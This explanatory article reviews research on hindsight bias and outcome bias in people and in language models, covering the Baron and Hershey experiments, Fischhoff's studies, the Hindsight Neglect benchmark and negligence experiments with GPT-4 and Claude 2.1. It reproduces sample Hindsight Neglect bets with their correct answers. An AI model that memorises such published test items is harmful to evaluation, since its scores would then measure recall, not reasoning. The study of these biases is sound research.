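# Hindsight bias, outcome bias and invented causes in language models' accounts of past events

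## Judging a decision once the result is known

Courts, hospitals, companies and historians nearly always review past decisions after learning how things turned out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how that knowledge affects human judgment. The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them why something happened or whether somebody decided well.

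In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have it die from it. The students read one version in which the operation succeeded and another in which the man died, and rated the decision in each on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had made the same choice with the same information in both versions.

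### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and causal illusion

Three errors can occur in a review of this kind. **Hindsight bias** means judging a result, after learning it, to have been more likely or more foreseeable than it was given the information available beforehand. **Outcome bias** means rating a decision by its result when the result tells the judge nothing new about what the decision-maker knew or did. A **causal illusion** is the belief that one thing causes another when the data show no relation between them.

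A reviewer who learns that the man died and concludes that anyone could have predicted it shows hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts the 8% figure but still marks the physician down for the death shows outcome bias. Suppose instead that the man lives and his family credits a herbal tea he drank on the ward. If patients who don't drink the tea recover just as often, the family has a causal illusion, regardless of whether the decision was good or the recovery was foreseeable.

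Researchers often treat hindsight bias and outcome bias as one, with some reason, because the first may lead to the second. News of a death may make the death seem more probable, which may then make the decision look worse. Baron and Hershey allowed for this route and for a direct one, in which the result changes the rating of the decision but not the judge's view of the odds. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, looked for both routes in the answers of 282 people in Britain and Germany, about two weeks after the 2012 Games. People who thought the Games had gone well also thought better of the decision to give them to London, which had been made seven years earlier (the correlation was 0.46 in the British sample and 0.36 in the German one). A sense that success had been foreseeable was independently but more weakly associated with approval of the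 decision, and the researchers found no evidence that the effect of the result passed through it. The data are correlational, and someone who always liked London as a host may have enjoyed the Games more for that reason. Still, they are a reason to test the two biases separately, since a judge may have one without the other.

A before-the-fact (*ex ante*) judgment uses only what people could know before the result, and an after-the-fact (*ex post*) judgment also uses the result.

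### How likely the result seemed

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints in full the 1975 experiments that began research on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely and the mountains suited their raids, while the older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains. One group read only this passage, then divided 100% probability among four possible endings. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence, which reported a different ending as true for each group. Only one ending can have happened, so three of these four groups received a false report. They too gave the probability of each ending in light of the passage.

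| Ending of the war | Average probability with no ending reported | Average probability when the passage reported this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used four events in six runs of the experiment, which gave 24 comparisons. In all of them, students who had read a reported ending gave it a higher probability than students who had read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reports also changed which facts the students thought important. On a seven-point scale of importance, students who had read of a British victory gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11, and those who had read no ending gave it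 4.28. Fischhoff proposed that readers combine the ending with everything else they know about the event and try to make it all fit together. This produces a causal story, meaning a coherent account of why something happened, whether or not the evidence supports it.

Asking people to ignore the ending did little to reduce the bias. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and they still rated the reported endings 9.2 points too likely. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had read no ending, and their guesses for the reported endings were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure differs significantly from the original 10.8 points.

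Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of *d* = 0.60, a difference between groups of 0.6 standard deviations. One of the failures is *Hindsight Bias*, in which Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not, and the pooled effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, has the same subject and reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may rest on the same data. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 earlier studies and found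 a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Its size varied with people's familiarity with the task, and almanac questions, which ask for general knowledge, could make it unusually large. Hindsight bias in people therefore seems real but modest on average, and a large effect in a single experiment may be due in large part to the material used.

### How good the decision seemed

The bypass case was one of 15 that Baron and Hershey gave to 20 students in their first experiment. Every student rated both versions of each case, with other cases in between, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The two ratings were equal in 46% of the pairs. In 44% the student rated the decision higher when it had turned out well, and in 9% when it had turned out badly. The average gap was 0.70 points. The researchers then asked the last eight students whether they ought to take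 results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had not taken results into account, but all four had given higher average ratings to the decisions with good results.

Readers of a medical case may suspect that the physician knew something the story leaves out. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles. They told 40 students to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every chance event and that the person choosing had no relevant information beyond what the students had. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble has the higher expected value (the average payout over many plays), at $240. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also depended on the gamble's result when he took the certain $200. They rated that choice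 15.1 if he then learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won.

Baron and Hershey offered two explanations for why results sway people who, when asked, mostly deny that results matter. They suspected that a death during surgery draws attention to the risk of death as an argument against operating, and that this argument stays prominent when the judge tries to reconsider the decision afresh. To test this, they had students rate the importance of the arguments on each side. When a physician had chosen the operation, students gave the arguments in favour more weight after a good result. This did not happen when the patient had chosen the operation, or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, and Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy. They also suggested, more simply, that judging decisions by results is a useful habit in ordinary life,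 and that people carry it into cases where it has no use.

A further experiment guarded against the possibility that some people take "a bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly. The analysis kept decision ratings only from students who said that the result should not count, and the instructions stressed that the physician never performs the procedure and has no say in who does. The gap remained but was small, at 2.9 points on the 60-point scale.

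The outcome had a much larger effect on ratings when each person saw only one version. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online and told each of them either that the operation had succeeded or that it had failed. On the original scale from 3 to −3, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure. When the patient had made the choice himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are large (*d* = 1.10 and 0.77), and the design is closer to real life, where a reviewer sees only one result.

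The replication provides weaker evidence that people break their own rule, because most of its participants did not hold that rule. When asked whether the result should count, participants gave average answers above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". The 44 people who said it should not count still showed the gap in their ratings (1.71 against 0.96), but that is a small sample. Nobody rated the case without an ending, so the experiment cannot separate credit for success from blame for failure. Aiyer and colleagues also cite work outside the laboratory on basketball coaches, who are more likely to change strategy after a loss even when the loss was too narrow to be informative.

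### When a result is fair evidence

It is still reasonable to learn from results. Baron and Hershey noted that when the decider knew things that the person judging does not, the result is a clue to what the decider knew. Someone who hears only that a space shuttle has crashed may reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin makes a similar point about the law, objecting to treating the result only as a source of bias to keep from jurors, since a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision.

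How much evidence it provides is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that 20% of surgeons are careless, that harm follows 15% of careless operations, and that it follows 5% of careful ones. Out of 1,000 operations, careless surgeons perform 200 and harm 30 patients. Careful surgeons perform the other 800 and harm 40. A reviewer who knows only that a patient came to harm is looking at one of those 70 cases, and in 30 of them the surgeon was careless. As a formula, which is Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

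P(careless | harm) = (0.20 × 0.15) / (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.07 ≈ 43%

The harm rightly raises the chance of carelessness from 20% to about 43%. The surgeon was still more likely careful than careless, and a reviewer who puts the chance of carelessness at 80% has gone far beyond the evidence. A good result is much weaker evidence of care. Careless surgeons treated 170 of the 930 patients who came to no harm, so a good result lowers the chance of carelessness only from 20% to 18%.

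If the reviewer instead has a file of everything the surgeon knew and did, the reviewer can judge from the file alone whether the surgeon was careless, and the harm should not change that judgment. The 40 careful operations that ended in harm were still careful. Most real files record only part of what the surgeon knew and did. Suppose the reviewer reads such a file and puts the chance of carelessness at 5% before learning the result. If harm is still three times as likely after a careless operation, learning of the harm should raise that chance to about 14%. That is a rise of 9 percentage points, compared with the 23 points that were justified when the reviewer had no file.

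Another legitimate use of results is to teach people the odds. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where each red card is some evidence about the share of red cards. Draws from an ordinary deck, with each card replaced before the next draw, teach nothing because the player already knows the share. Like draws from the unknown deck, a run of deaths might show a hospital that its 8% figure is too low. That would be a reason to decide differently next time, but it would not make the earlier physician, who had only the 8% figure, a worse decision maker.

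The surgeon example gives a test for outcome bias. A judge who learns the result should change the rating only as far as the result is evidence of what the decider knew or did. Any further change is bias. When an experimenter has stated all the odds and facts, the rating should not change.

### Is hindsight bias a mistake at all?

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Hedden thinks psychologists have been too quick to treat hindsight bias as an error. On one of Hedden's definitions, a person shows hindsight bias when learning that an event happened raises their estimate of how strongly the decider's evidence had supported it beforehand. Hedden argues that the evidence often justifies such a rise.

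Part of the argument extends the surgeon example to other cases where the person judging a decision lacks evidence that was available at the time. A juror deciding whether a railway should have foreseen a derailment gets briefing papers, but a long-serving railway employee knew far more than any briefing can convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment gives the juror some reason to think that the employee's fuller evidence pointed to danger.

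Hedden's more surprising claim is that hindsight can be rational even for a judge who has all the original evidence, because it is often hard to tell what evidence supports. For example, an analyst might have raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but have forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version of the formula puts the chance of cancer after exposure at 0.999, and the other puts it at 0.001. Because the analyst has no idea which is right, they are 50% confident that a given exposed person will get the cancer. If the person then gets it, the analyst should become nearly certain that 0.999 was the correct reading of the data. Hedden supports this with a symmetry in probability theory. If learning that the evidence strongly supports H should make a person more confident of H, then learning H should make that person more confident that the evidence strongly supported it.

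Given people's uncertainty about the formula, revising upward is the right response. A perfect reasoner might never have been unsure about it, but people are not perfect reasoners, and Hedden doubts that even perfect reasoners would be certain of all such things. The essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* similarly argues that when people's earlier opinion is unclear, some upward shift in how they remember their forecasts is reasonable. Fischhoff describes such a shift in a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. People who had made forecasts beforehand later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

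Hedden accepts that people can revise their judgments too much after learning a result, or revise them to protect their self-esteem. But he warns that if much of the revision is justified, keeping the result from jurors may make their verdicts less accurate.

In *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, Gerken (2024) replies that psychologists often already recognise the principles behind Hedden's argument, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them, and that the evidence for both biases remains ample. The older papers support much of this reply. Baron and Hershey made the point about missing evidence in 1988 and designed their experiments to exclude it. Fischhoff conceded in 1975 that the shift could reflect what readers learn from the ending, but his reasons for doubting this were historians' remarks about how inevitable the past comes to look,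 which are weak evidence.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hedden counts any upward revision as hindsight bias, whereas the definition given earlier requires the judge's final probability to be higher than the information supported. Hedden's argument therefore allows that this error may occur but makes it harder to demonstrate. Nobody can say what probability the Gurkha passage supported, so an average rise of 10.8 points does not by itself show that the readers reasoned badly. The students who guessed other people's answers had the same passage as those people, so neither group lacked evidence the other had, but the students could still take the ending as a hint about how to read the passage. A reader who trusts a false report may also reason well and reach a wrong probability.

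The students in the roulette experiment, however, knew the odds and knew that the man choosing had no private information. They could learn nothing about the quality of his choice from whether he won or lost, yet they changed their ratings anyway. This outcome bias is the clearest error among the human experiments described here. Supporting a claim of hindsight bias also requires known odds, or some other way to establish what a well-informed person should have believed beforehand.

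### What is different about language models

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and people wrote most of what that collection says about any event after the event was over. People who write histories of a war or post-mortems on a bankrupt company know the ending and choose their facts accordingly, so the model is trained on the facts and the ending together. Its training text contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff, and it has information about later events only if a user supplies it or the model can search for it. Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which researchers often call a chain of thought. A reviewer can inspect this reasoning, but it may not mention everything that influenced the answer. Companies and researchers also use language models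 as model judges, to grade the work of people or other models, and a model judge is often given the final result along with the work. Fischhoff could keep the ending from a group of readers by leaving out one sentence. Experimenters can't do this with a model and a famous event, because the ending is already in the training text, so they have to invent cases or use events from after the cutoff.

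## Bets judged by expected value or by result

The simplest cases an experimenter can invent are bets with stated odds, such as the roulette gambles in Baron and Hershey's experiments. Suppose that a bet offers a 20% chance of winning $200 and an 80% chance of losing $10. Its expected value is:

EV = (0.20 × $200) − (0.80 × $10) = $40 − $8 = +$32

The bet is worth taking for anyone who can spare $10, although it loses four times out of five. A judge who calls the decision a mistake because the bettor lost $10 shows outcome bias.

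A test called Hindsight Neglect checks whether language models judge bets by their result rather than their expected value. An anonymous entrant, "The Floating Droid", submitted it in 2022 to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that the contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes.

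Each of the 315 questions in Hindsight Neglect describes eleven bets. The first ten come with the correct answer, and in all ten the good bets (those with a positive expected value) won and the bad ones lost. The model has to judge the eleventh, whose result doesn't match its expected value. According to *Emergent inabilities?* (2023), a study that used the same task, this bet may be a bad one that won or a good one that lost. The model must say whether the bettor made the right decision, Y or N, and the researchers take the letter it gives the higher probability as its answer.

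The table shows two of the solved bets from the organisers' sample question, the bet that the model has to judge, and the $32 bet for comparison.

| Bet | Expected value | Result | Right decision, going by expected value? | Right decision, going by result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved: 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No | No |
| Solved: 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes | Yes |
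| To judge: 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No | Yes |
| For comparison: 80% chance of losing $10, 20% chance of winning $200 | +$32.00 | Lost $10 | Yes | No |

The question never mentions expected value. The model has only the ten solved bets to indicate what "the right decision" means, and their answers are the same whether bets are judged by expected value or by result.

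### How accuracy fell with size and then recovered

The results from 2022 and 2023 come from models that developers have since replaced. McKenzie and colleagues found that the smallest models were right about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy fell below that level in models trained with more than about 10²² arithmetic operations. The drop was steep in models from the AI companies Anthropic and DeepMind. Anthropic's models of every size also got worse at the task as they trained on more text.

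A score well below 50% is informative because the result of the eleventh bet always suggests the wrong answer. A model that is right 20% of the time gave the answer that matches the result the other 80% of the time.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the task to four sizes of PaLM, a Google language model. Size is the number of parameters, the values adjusted in training. The first row of the table below gives the scores on the standard question. For the second row, the researchers first showed the model another question from the test, chosen at random, with its correct answer. For the third, they used the same solved question every time. For the fourth, the solved question also included written reasoning, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before answering.

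| What the model was given | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| A random solved question first | 53.0% | 21.3% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
| A fixed solved question first | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| The fixed solved question, with written reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

OpenAI's models followed a similar course, with accuracy falling across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then jumping to 100% in GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this reversal as an example of how hard it is to predict some abilities from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses Hindsight Neglect, with the 2023 graph, to illustrate tasks that get harder for models as they grow.

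Both research teams explain the curve similarly. The smallest models can neither weigh the odds nor spot a pattern in the solved bets, so they guess. Medium-sized models pick up the pattern that the answer is Y when the bettor wins and N when the bettor loses, and apply it to the eleventh bet. The largest models infer that the question is about the odds. Wei and colleagues call their version speculative and ran no experiment to test it. This explanation would account for the two similar, middling scores in the first row of the table. The smallest PaLM was probably guessing, and the 62-billion-parameter model may have followed the odds on some questions and the result on others.

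### Why a wrong answer need not show a bias

Readers of the contest's announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, objected that a model that judges these bets by their results may not be making a mistake. All ten solved bets fit the rule "winning is good, losing is bad" as well as they fit expected value, and one commenter thought most people would find the first rule more natural. Another commenter compared the task to a list of questions about which of two objects is heavier, where the heavier object always comes first (elephant or ant, house or table, potato or pea) until the last question, "feather or tiger?" A model that answers "feather" has probably learned to pick the first option, and nobody would conclude that it generally overrates the weight of feathers.

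A model can get Hindsight Neglect wrong in the same way, by learning from the examples to follow results. A standing bias is a tendency to judge by results without such examples. To find one, an experimenter would leave out the solved bets, describe the same bet once with a win and once with a loss, and compare the two answers, much as Baron and Hershey did with their students. Hindsight Neglect doesn't allow this comparison, because every question includes the ten solved bets and the result of the eleventh always conflicts with the odds.

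One commenter asked whether the problem would go away if the examples included a bet whose result went against its expected value. The second row of the PaLM table comes close to answering this. Every question in the test ends with such a bet, so the model saw one in the extra solved question, along with ten more ordinary bets. Only expected value fits the answers to all 21 solved bets. The 8-billion-parameter model still followed the result nearly four times out of five, which suggests that ambiguity in the examples is only part of the explanation.

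Part of the remainder may be due to lack of skill. Even with written reasoning, the 8-billion model scored only 56.5%, little better than guessing, so it may have been unable to work out expected values. The 62-billion model was right 61.3% of the time after the fixed solved question and 90.8% of the time when it also wrote out its reasoning, so it could weigh the odds but often failed to when it had to answer at once. That failure is equally compatible with a standing preference for results and with a preference for whatever is easiest to use, since a model can read "ends up losing" directly but has to do two multiplications and a subtraction to find an expected value.

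### Newer models

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested whether models do worse when they reason for longer. As part of this, they reran nine of the prize-winning tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can all write out long reasoning before they answer. For Claude, they set a budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and added phrases such as "think harder". They also ran it with reasoning switched off. The OpenAI models don't allow that, so for them they used the built-in low, medium and high reasoning settings.

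On Hindsight Neglect and a similar task with algebra questions, accuracy barely changed with the length of the reasoning, and most of the models scored close to perfect. The weakness that written reasoning had reduced in PaLM had therefore largely disappeared by 2025, even at the shortest reasoning lengths. But the organisers had published the questions, the answers and an explanation of the trap more than two years earlier, so the newer models may have been trained on all of these. A new set of bets would be a better test.

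Irrelevant information could still mislead these models in other tasks. Gema and colleagues also told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4, a larger relative of Sonnet 4, was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer.

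More recent models also handle expected value well when they choose bets for themselves. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a sure sum. GPT-5.2 took 99.2% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure sum and 2.6% of those with a lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 83.5% and 10.8%. It may have turned down some of the good gambles out of caution, because it took only 31.6% of those whose expected value equalled the sure sum. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, took 53.6% of the gambles with the lower expected value. The models made these choices before any result, so the figures show that newer models can weigh stated odds, which is only part of reviewing somebody else's bet fairly.

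### What a right answer shows

To pass Hindsight Neglect, a model must ignore the result of a bet after ten examples have encouraged it to judge by results. This is harder than judging a single bet with no examples, and passing is good evidence that the model can separate a decision from its result when it is given the odds.

However, the task would miss a smaller bias because it allows only two answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), people rated the decision in Baron and Hershey's bypass case at 1.66 on average after a success and 0.88 after a death, on the scale from 3 to −3. Both averages fall on the "correct" side, so a yes-or-no question might have shown no bias. This may be why the crowd workers who checked a sample of the Hindsight Neglect questions agreed with every official answer.

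The sample bets are also easy. In each of the three that the organisers print in full, the more likely result involves the larger sum. A model could judge all three correctly by checking whether a win or a loss was more likely, without calculating anything. The same method would get the $32 bet wrong, because that bet usually loses but pays far more when it wins.

Despite its name, Hindsight Neglect can detect outcome bias but not hindsight bias, because the question states the probability and the model doesn't have to estimate it.

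*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how 20 models chose bets when they were told the odds and when they saw only a history of earlier results. Models trained to reason before answering chose much the same way in both conditions, while the choices of ordinary conversational models differed considerably. This again concerns choosing bets rather than reviewing them, and a long record of the same bet is a good guide to the odds. Most decisions that people review have no such record. For example, a court that asks whether a company should have prevented an accident usually has to estimate the risk itself, knowing that the accident happened.

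## Negligence judgments with and without an accident

Under the standard American legal definition, people are negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial risk, and reckless if they were aware of it and took it without justification. The test is how the risk would have looked to a reasonable person at the time, so a juror who thinks the danger was greater because the accident happened is misapplying it.

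Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments to find out how often people make this mistake and why (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*). Almeida, Nunes and colleagues gave two of those experiments to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b and Google's Gemini Pro (*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, 2023). This is still the closest test of hindsight bias in language models, but all four models date from 2023 and their developers have long since replaced them.

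### A flood on a strawberry farm

The story is about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her pickers near a river. The river flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection before without needing it, and this year she believes there will be no flood, so she spends the money on new kitchens for the workers' houses. In the neutral ending, the river stays low all season and the pickers are happy with their new kitchens. In the bad ending, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses within hours. Several pickers are badly hurt, and a worker and his two children die.

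After reading one of the endings, people gave six ratings.

| Rating | What the question asked | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | How likely a flood was this year, from an objective point of view | 0 to 100 |
| Subjective probability | Whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood (researchers reversed the scores) | 0 to 100 |
| Recklessness | Whether she was aware of a substantial risk of a flood | 1 to 7 |
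| Negligence | Whether she should have been aware of one | 1 to 7 |
| Blame | How blameworthy she is for not installing the protection | 1 to 7 |
| Punishment | How much punishment she deserves for it | 1 to 7 |

Among 169 Americans, those who read about the deaths gave higher ratings on all six. Measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), the differences ranged from 0.33 for recklessness to 1.18 for punishment, and were 0.66 and 0.78 for the two probabilities. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

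The ratings also suggest how the flood led to blame. People who read the bad ending thought Ms. Russel had had less reason to feel safe, so they found her more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. After accounting for those two steps, the analysis found no significant direct effect of the ending on blame. For punishment, however, about two thirds of the ending's effect was direct. The analysis relies on correlations between answers that each person gave in a fixed order, so the order of causes is partly an assumption. Results were similar for a second story, in which a man speeds through a deserted intersection and either meets nobody or hits another car.

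### What the models answered after one ending

Almeida and colleagues used a version of the experiment in which people estimate both probabilities before they learn the ending, then give all six ratings. The effects in 175 people were a little smaller in this version. The largest was 0.83, for punishment, and the effect for recklessness was no longer significant.

The researchers ran each model 100 times. In each run, the model first made the two early estimates. It then received those estimates back, along with one of the endings and the six questions. The researchers instructed it to answer only with numbers and not to explain its reasoning, so none of these models could reason in writing before answering.

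In GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the flood raised all six ratings, with effects between 1.43 and 5.97, all well above the largest effect in people. In Gemini Pro, the flood significantly raised only the two probabilities (3.00 and 2.70).

Many runs failed to produce usable answers, even though Almeida and colleagues interpreted answers leniently, for example reading a 60 on a seven-point scale as a 6. GPT-4 gave 99 valid sets of answers out of 100, Claude 2.1 gave 77, Llama 2 gave 54 and Gemini Pro gave 28. The researchers suspected that Gemini Pro was not responding properly to the task, so the absence of effects in its negligence and blame judgments is poor evidence that it was fairer than the other models.

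The discarded runs may also have distorted the results for Llama 2. Its early estimates differed between the two groups by 0.60, even though the model had read the same text in both groups at that point. This effect is about as large as the ones Kneer and Skoczeń found in people. Chance could produce such a gap, but rarely (*p* = 0.002). The ending may also have affected which runs gave valid answers, in which case the two groups were differently selected sets of runs.

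### Why the effects in models look so large

An effect of 5.97 does not mean that the flood moved the model's ratings seven times as far as it moved people's. The formula is:

*d* = (average rating after the flood − average rating without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation, which measures the spread of answers within a group, averaged 1.62 in people and 0.88 in the models. If the flood raises a rating by 1.34 points, the effect size in people is 1.34 / 1.62 = 0.83, the largest effect found in this version of the experiment. The same 1.34 points would give an effect size of 1.34 / 0.88 = 1.52 in a model with the average spread, and about 6 in a model whose answers hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

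The two spreads measure different things. The human spread reflects disagreement between 175 people with different experience and opinions, while the model's spread shows how much one system's answers vary when it receives the same question again. That variation depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Almeida and colleagues chose the temperatures after a few trial runs. A lower setting would probably have given larger effects from the same average ratings.

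In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tried to make models' answers vary as much as people's in experiments on whether somebody had broken a rule. For each model, they chose the temperature that gave the closest match. The spread was still only 0.59 in Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 in GPT-4o, compared with 1.16 in people. They warn that low variation has exaggerated effect sizes in earlier psychological experiments on models.

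There is better evidence that the models reacted more strongly than people. Almeida and colleagues also analysed the ratings without dividing them by the spread, and for each of the six ratings, the effect of the ending differed significantly between people and the four models. That test alone doesn't show who reacted most, but the researchers interpret the averages as showing that GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 were all more sensitive to the outcome than people were. It is hard to tell from *d* how much more sensitive they were, and it would be a mistake to say "several times more".

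The 99 runs show that GPT-4 reliably rated this farmer more harshly after a flood, but they aren't equivalent to the judgments of 99 jurors. The test used only one story, so the runs can't show whether GPT-4 would also rate a surgeon or a driver more harshly after a bad outcome.

### Both endings side by side

Kneer and Skoczeń wanted to know whether people who rate a flood as more likely after it happens are making a mistake by their own standards. They gave 84 people both versions of the story together, with the second farmer renamed Ms. Miller, and asked for all six ratings of each woman. Participants could see that only the ending differed, so anyone who thought the ending should affect a rating could give the two farmers different scores.

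Allowing for a few points of imprecision in the on-screen sliders, about four in five people gave the two farmers the same probabilities, and a similar share rated them equally negligent. But just over half gave them different punishment ratings. The difference in blame shrank but remained significant.

Almeida and colleagues gave the models the same comparison, without the early estimates. The table compares Claude 2.1 with people because that model has the most complete set of published effects. The figures for people who saw one ending come from the version with early estimates.

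| Rating | People, one ending | People, both endings | Claude 2.1, one ending | Claude 2.1, both endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.57 | 0.26 or less | 1.43 or more | 0.22 |
| Subjective probability | 0.49 | 0.26 or less | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 0.12 | 0.26 or less | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 0.46 | 0.26 | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 0.56 | 0.49 | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 0.83 | 0.63 | 2.86 | 5.62 |

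Claude 2.1 no longer gave the two farmers significantly different objective probabilities, but it still rated the unlucky one as far more reckless and negligent. The effects on its blame and punishment ratings grew. In Llama 2, every effect except the one on subjective probability grew, to between 3.32 and 6.01. Gemini Pro showed no significant differences on any rating, but it again gave few valid answers (27).

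GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern and was more consistent than people. Its ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence did not differ significantly between the two farmers, but it still assigned the unlucky one much more blame and punishment. GPT-4 had inflated the risk when it saw only one ending, yet it treated the two risks as equal when it could compare them.

This consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 put the objective probability of a flood at exactly 50% for both farmers in all 99 valid runs. Nothing in the story supports that figure, and GPT-4 may simply have chosen the middle of the scale. It also wrote all twelve ratings in one answer, so it could have copied the first farmer's ratings for the second. The comparison shows that GPT-4 could be consistent when the question made consistency easy, but not that it could estimate the risk to either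 farm sensibly. Jurors and accident investigators normally see only one ending, and in that situation the ending affected GPT-4's judgments more than people's.

### Is it wrong to blame the unlucky more?

Some philosophers would deny that all of this is bias. Kneer and Skoczeń introduce the dispute with two drivers, Frank and Su, who each drive to work rested, alert and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. If people are responsible only for what they control, a principle usually traced to Kant, Frank deserves no more blame than Su. Yet many people feel that Frank bears something that Su does not. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this conflict famous as the problem of moral luck.

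People who feel that an unlucky person deserves more blame can argue that the death of a child is part of what Frank has done, and that a judge who ignores it leaves out something that matters. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman that gives this view some support. In it, a student named Jenny welds metal in a sculpture class and may or may not burn her partner. People judged whether Jenny had acted wrongly by what she believed and wanted, but how much they blamed her also depended on whether her partner got burned. If people ordinarily consider consequences when they assign blame, doing so is not obviously an error.

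For blame, however, side-by-side comparisons give the opposite result. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, questioned the assumption that people judge lucky and unlucky agents differently on reflection. When their participants saw both cases together, the great majority judged the two agents alike. Kneer and Skoczeń found the same for most participants who read the flood story. They conclude that there is little puzzle to solve, because the feeling that Frank is worse than Su mostly disappears when people compare the two directly. The extra blame Frank gets from someone who has read only about him is then a mistake by that person's own standards.

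Kneer and Skoczeń reach a different conclusion about punishment. About half of their participants knowingly gave the unlucky farmer more punishment, and Kneer and Skoczeń accept that results are part of the everyday idea of deserved punishment. They suggest this is because punishment has practical purposes, such as deterrence, that go beyond judging character. But the outcome's effect on punishment was nearly twice as large when people saw only one ending, so part of it may still be bias. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, which studies people who abandon a crime they have begun, found a similar pattern. Seeing both outcomes halved the outcome's effect on blame, and punishment depended on the outcome whether people saw one or both.

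One weakness of the argument from comparisons is that people who see two cases together may rate them equally to look fair. A small group in each experiment still blamed the unlucky agent more, but this doesn't prove that they held a considered opinion, since Kneer and Skoczeń allow that some biases might survive a direct comparison. Even if nearly everyone agreed about Frank and Su, a philosopher could think the majority was wrong.

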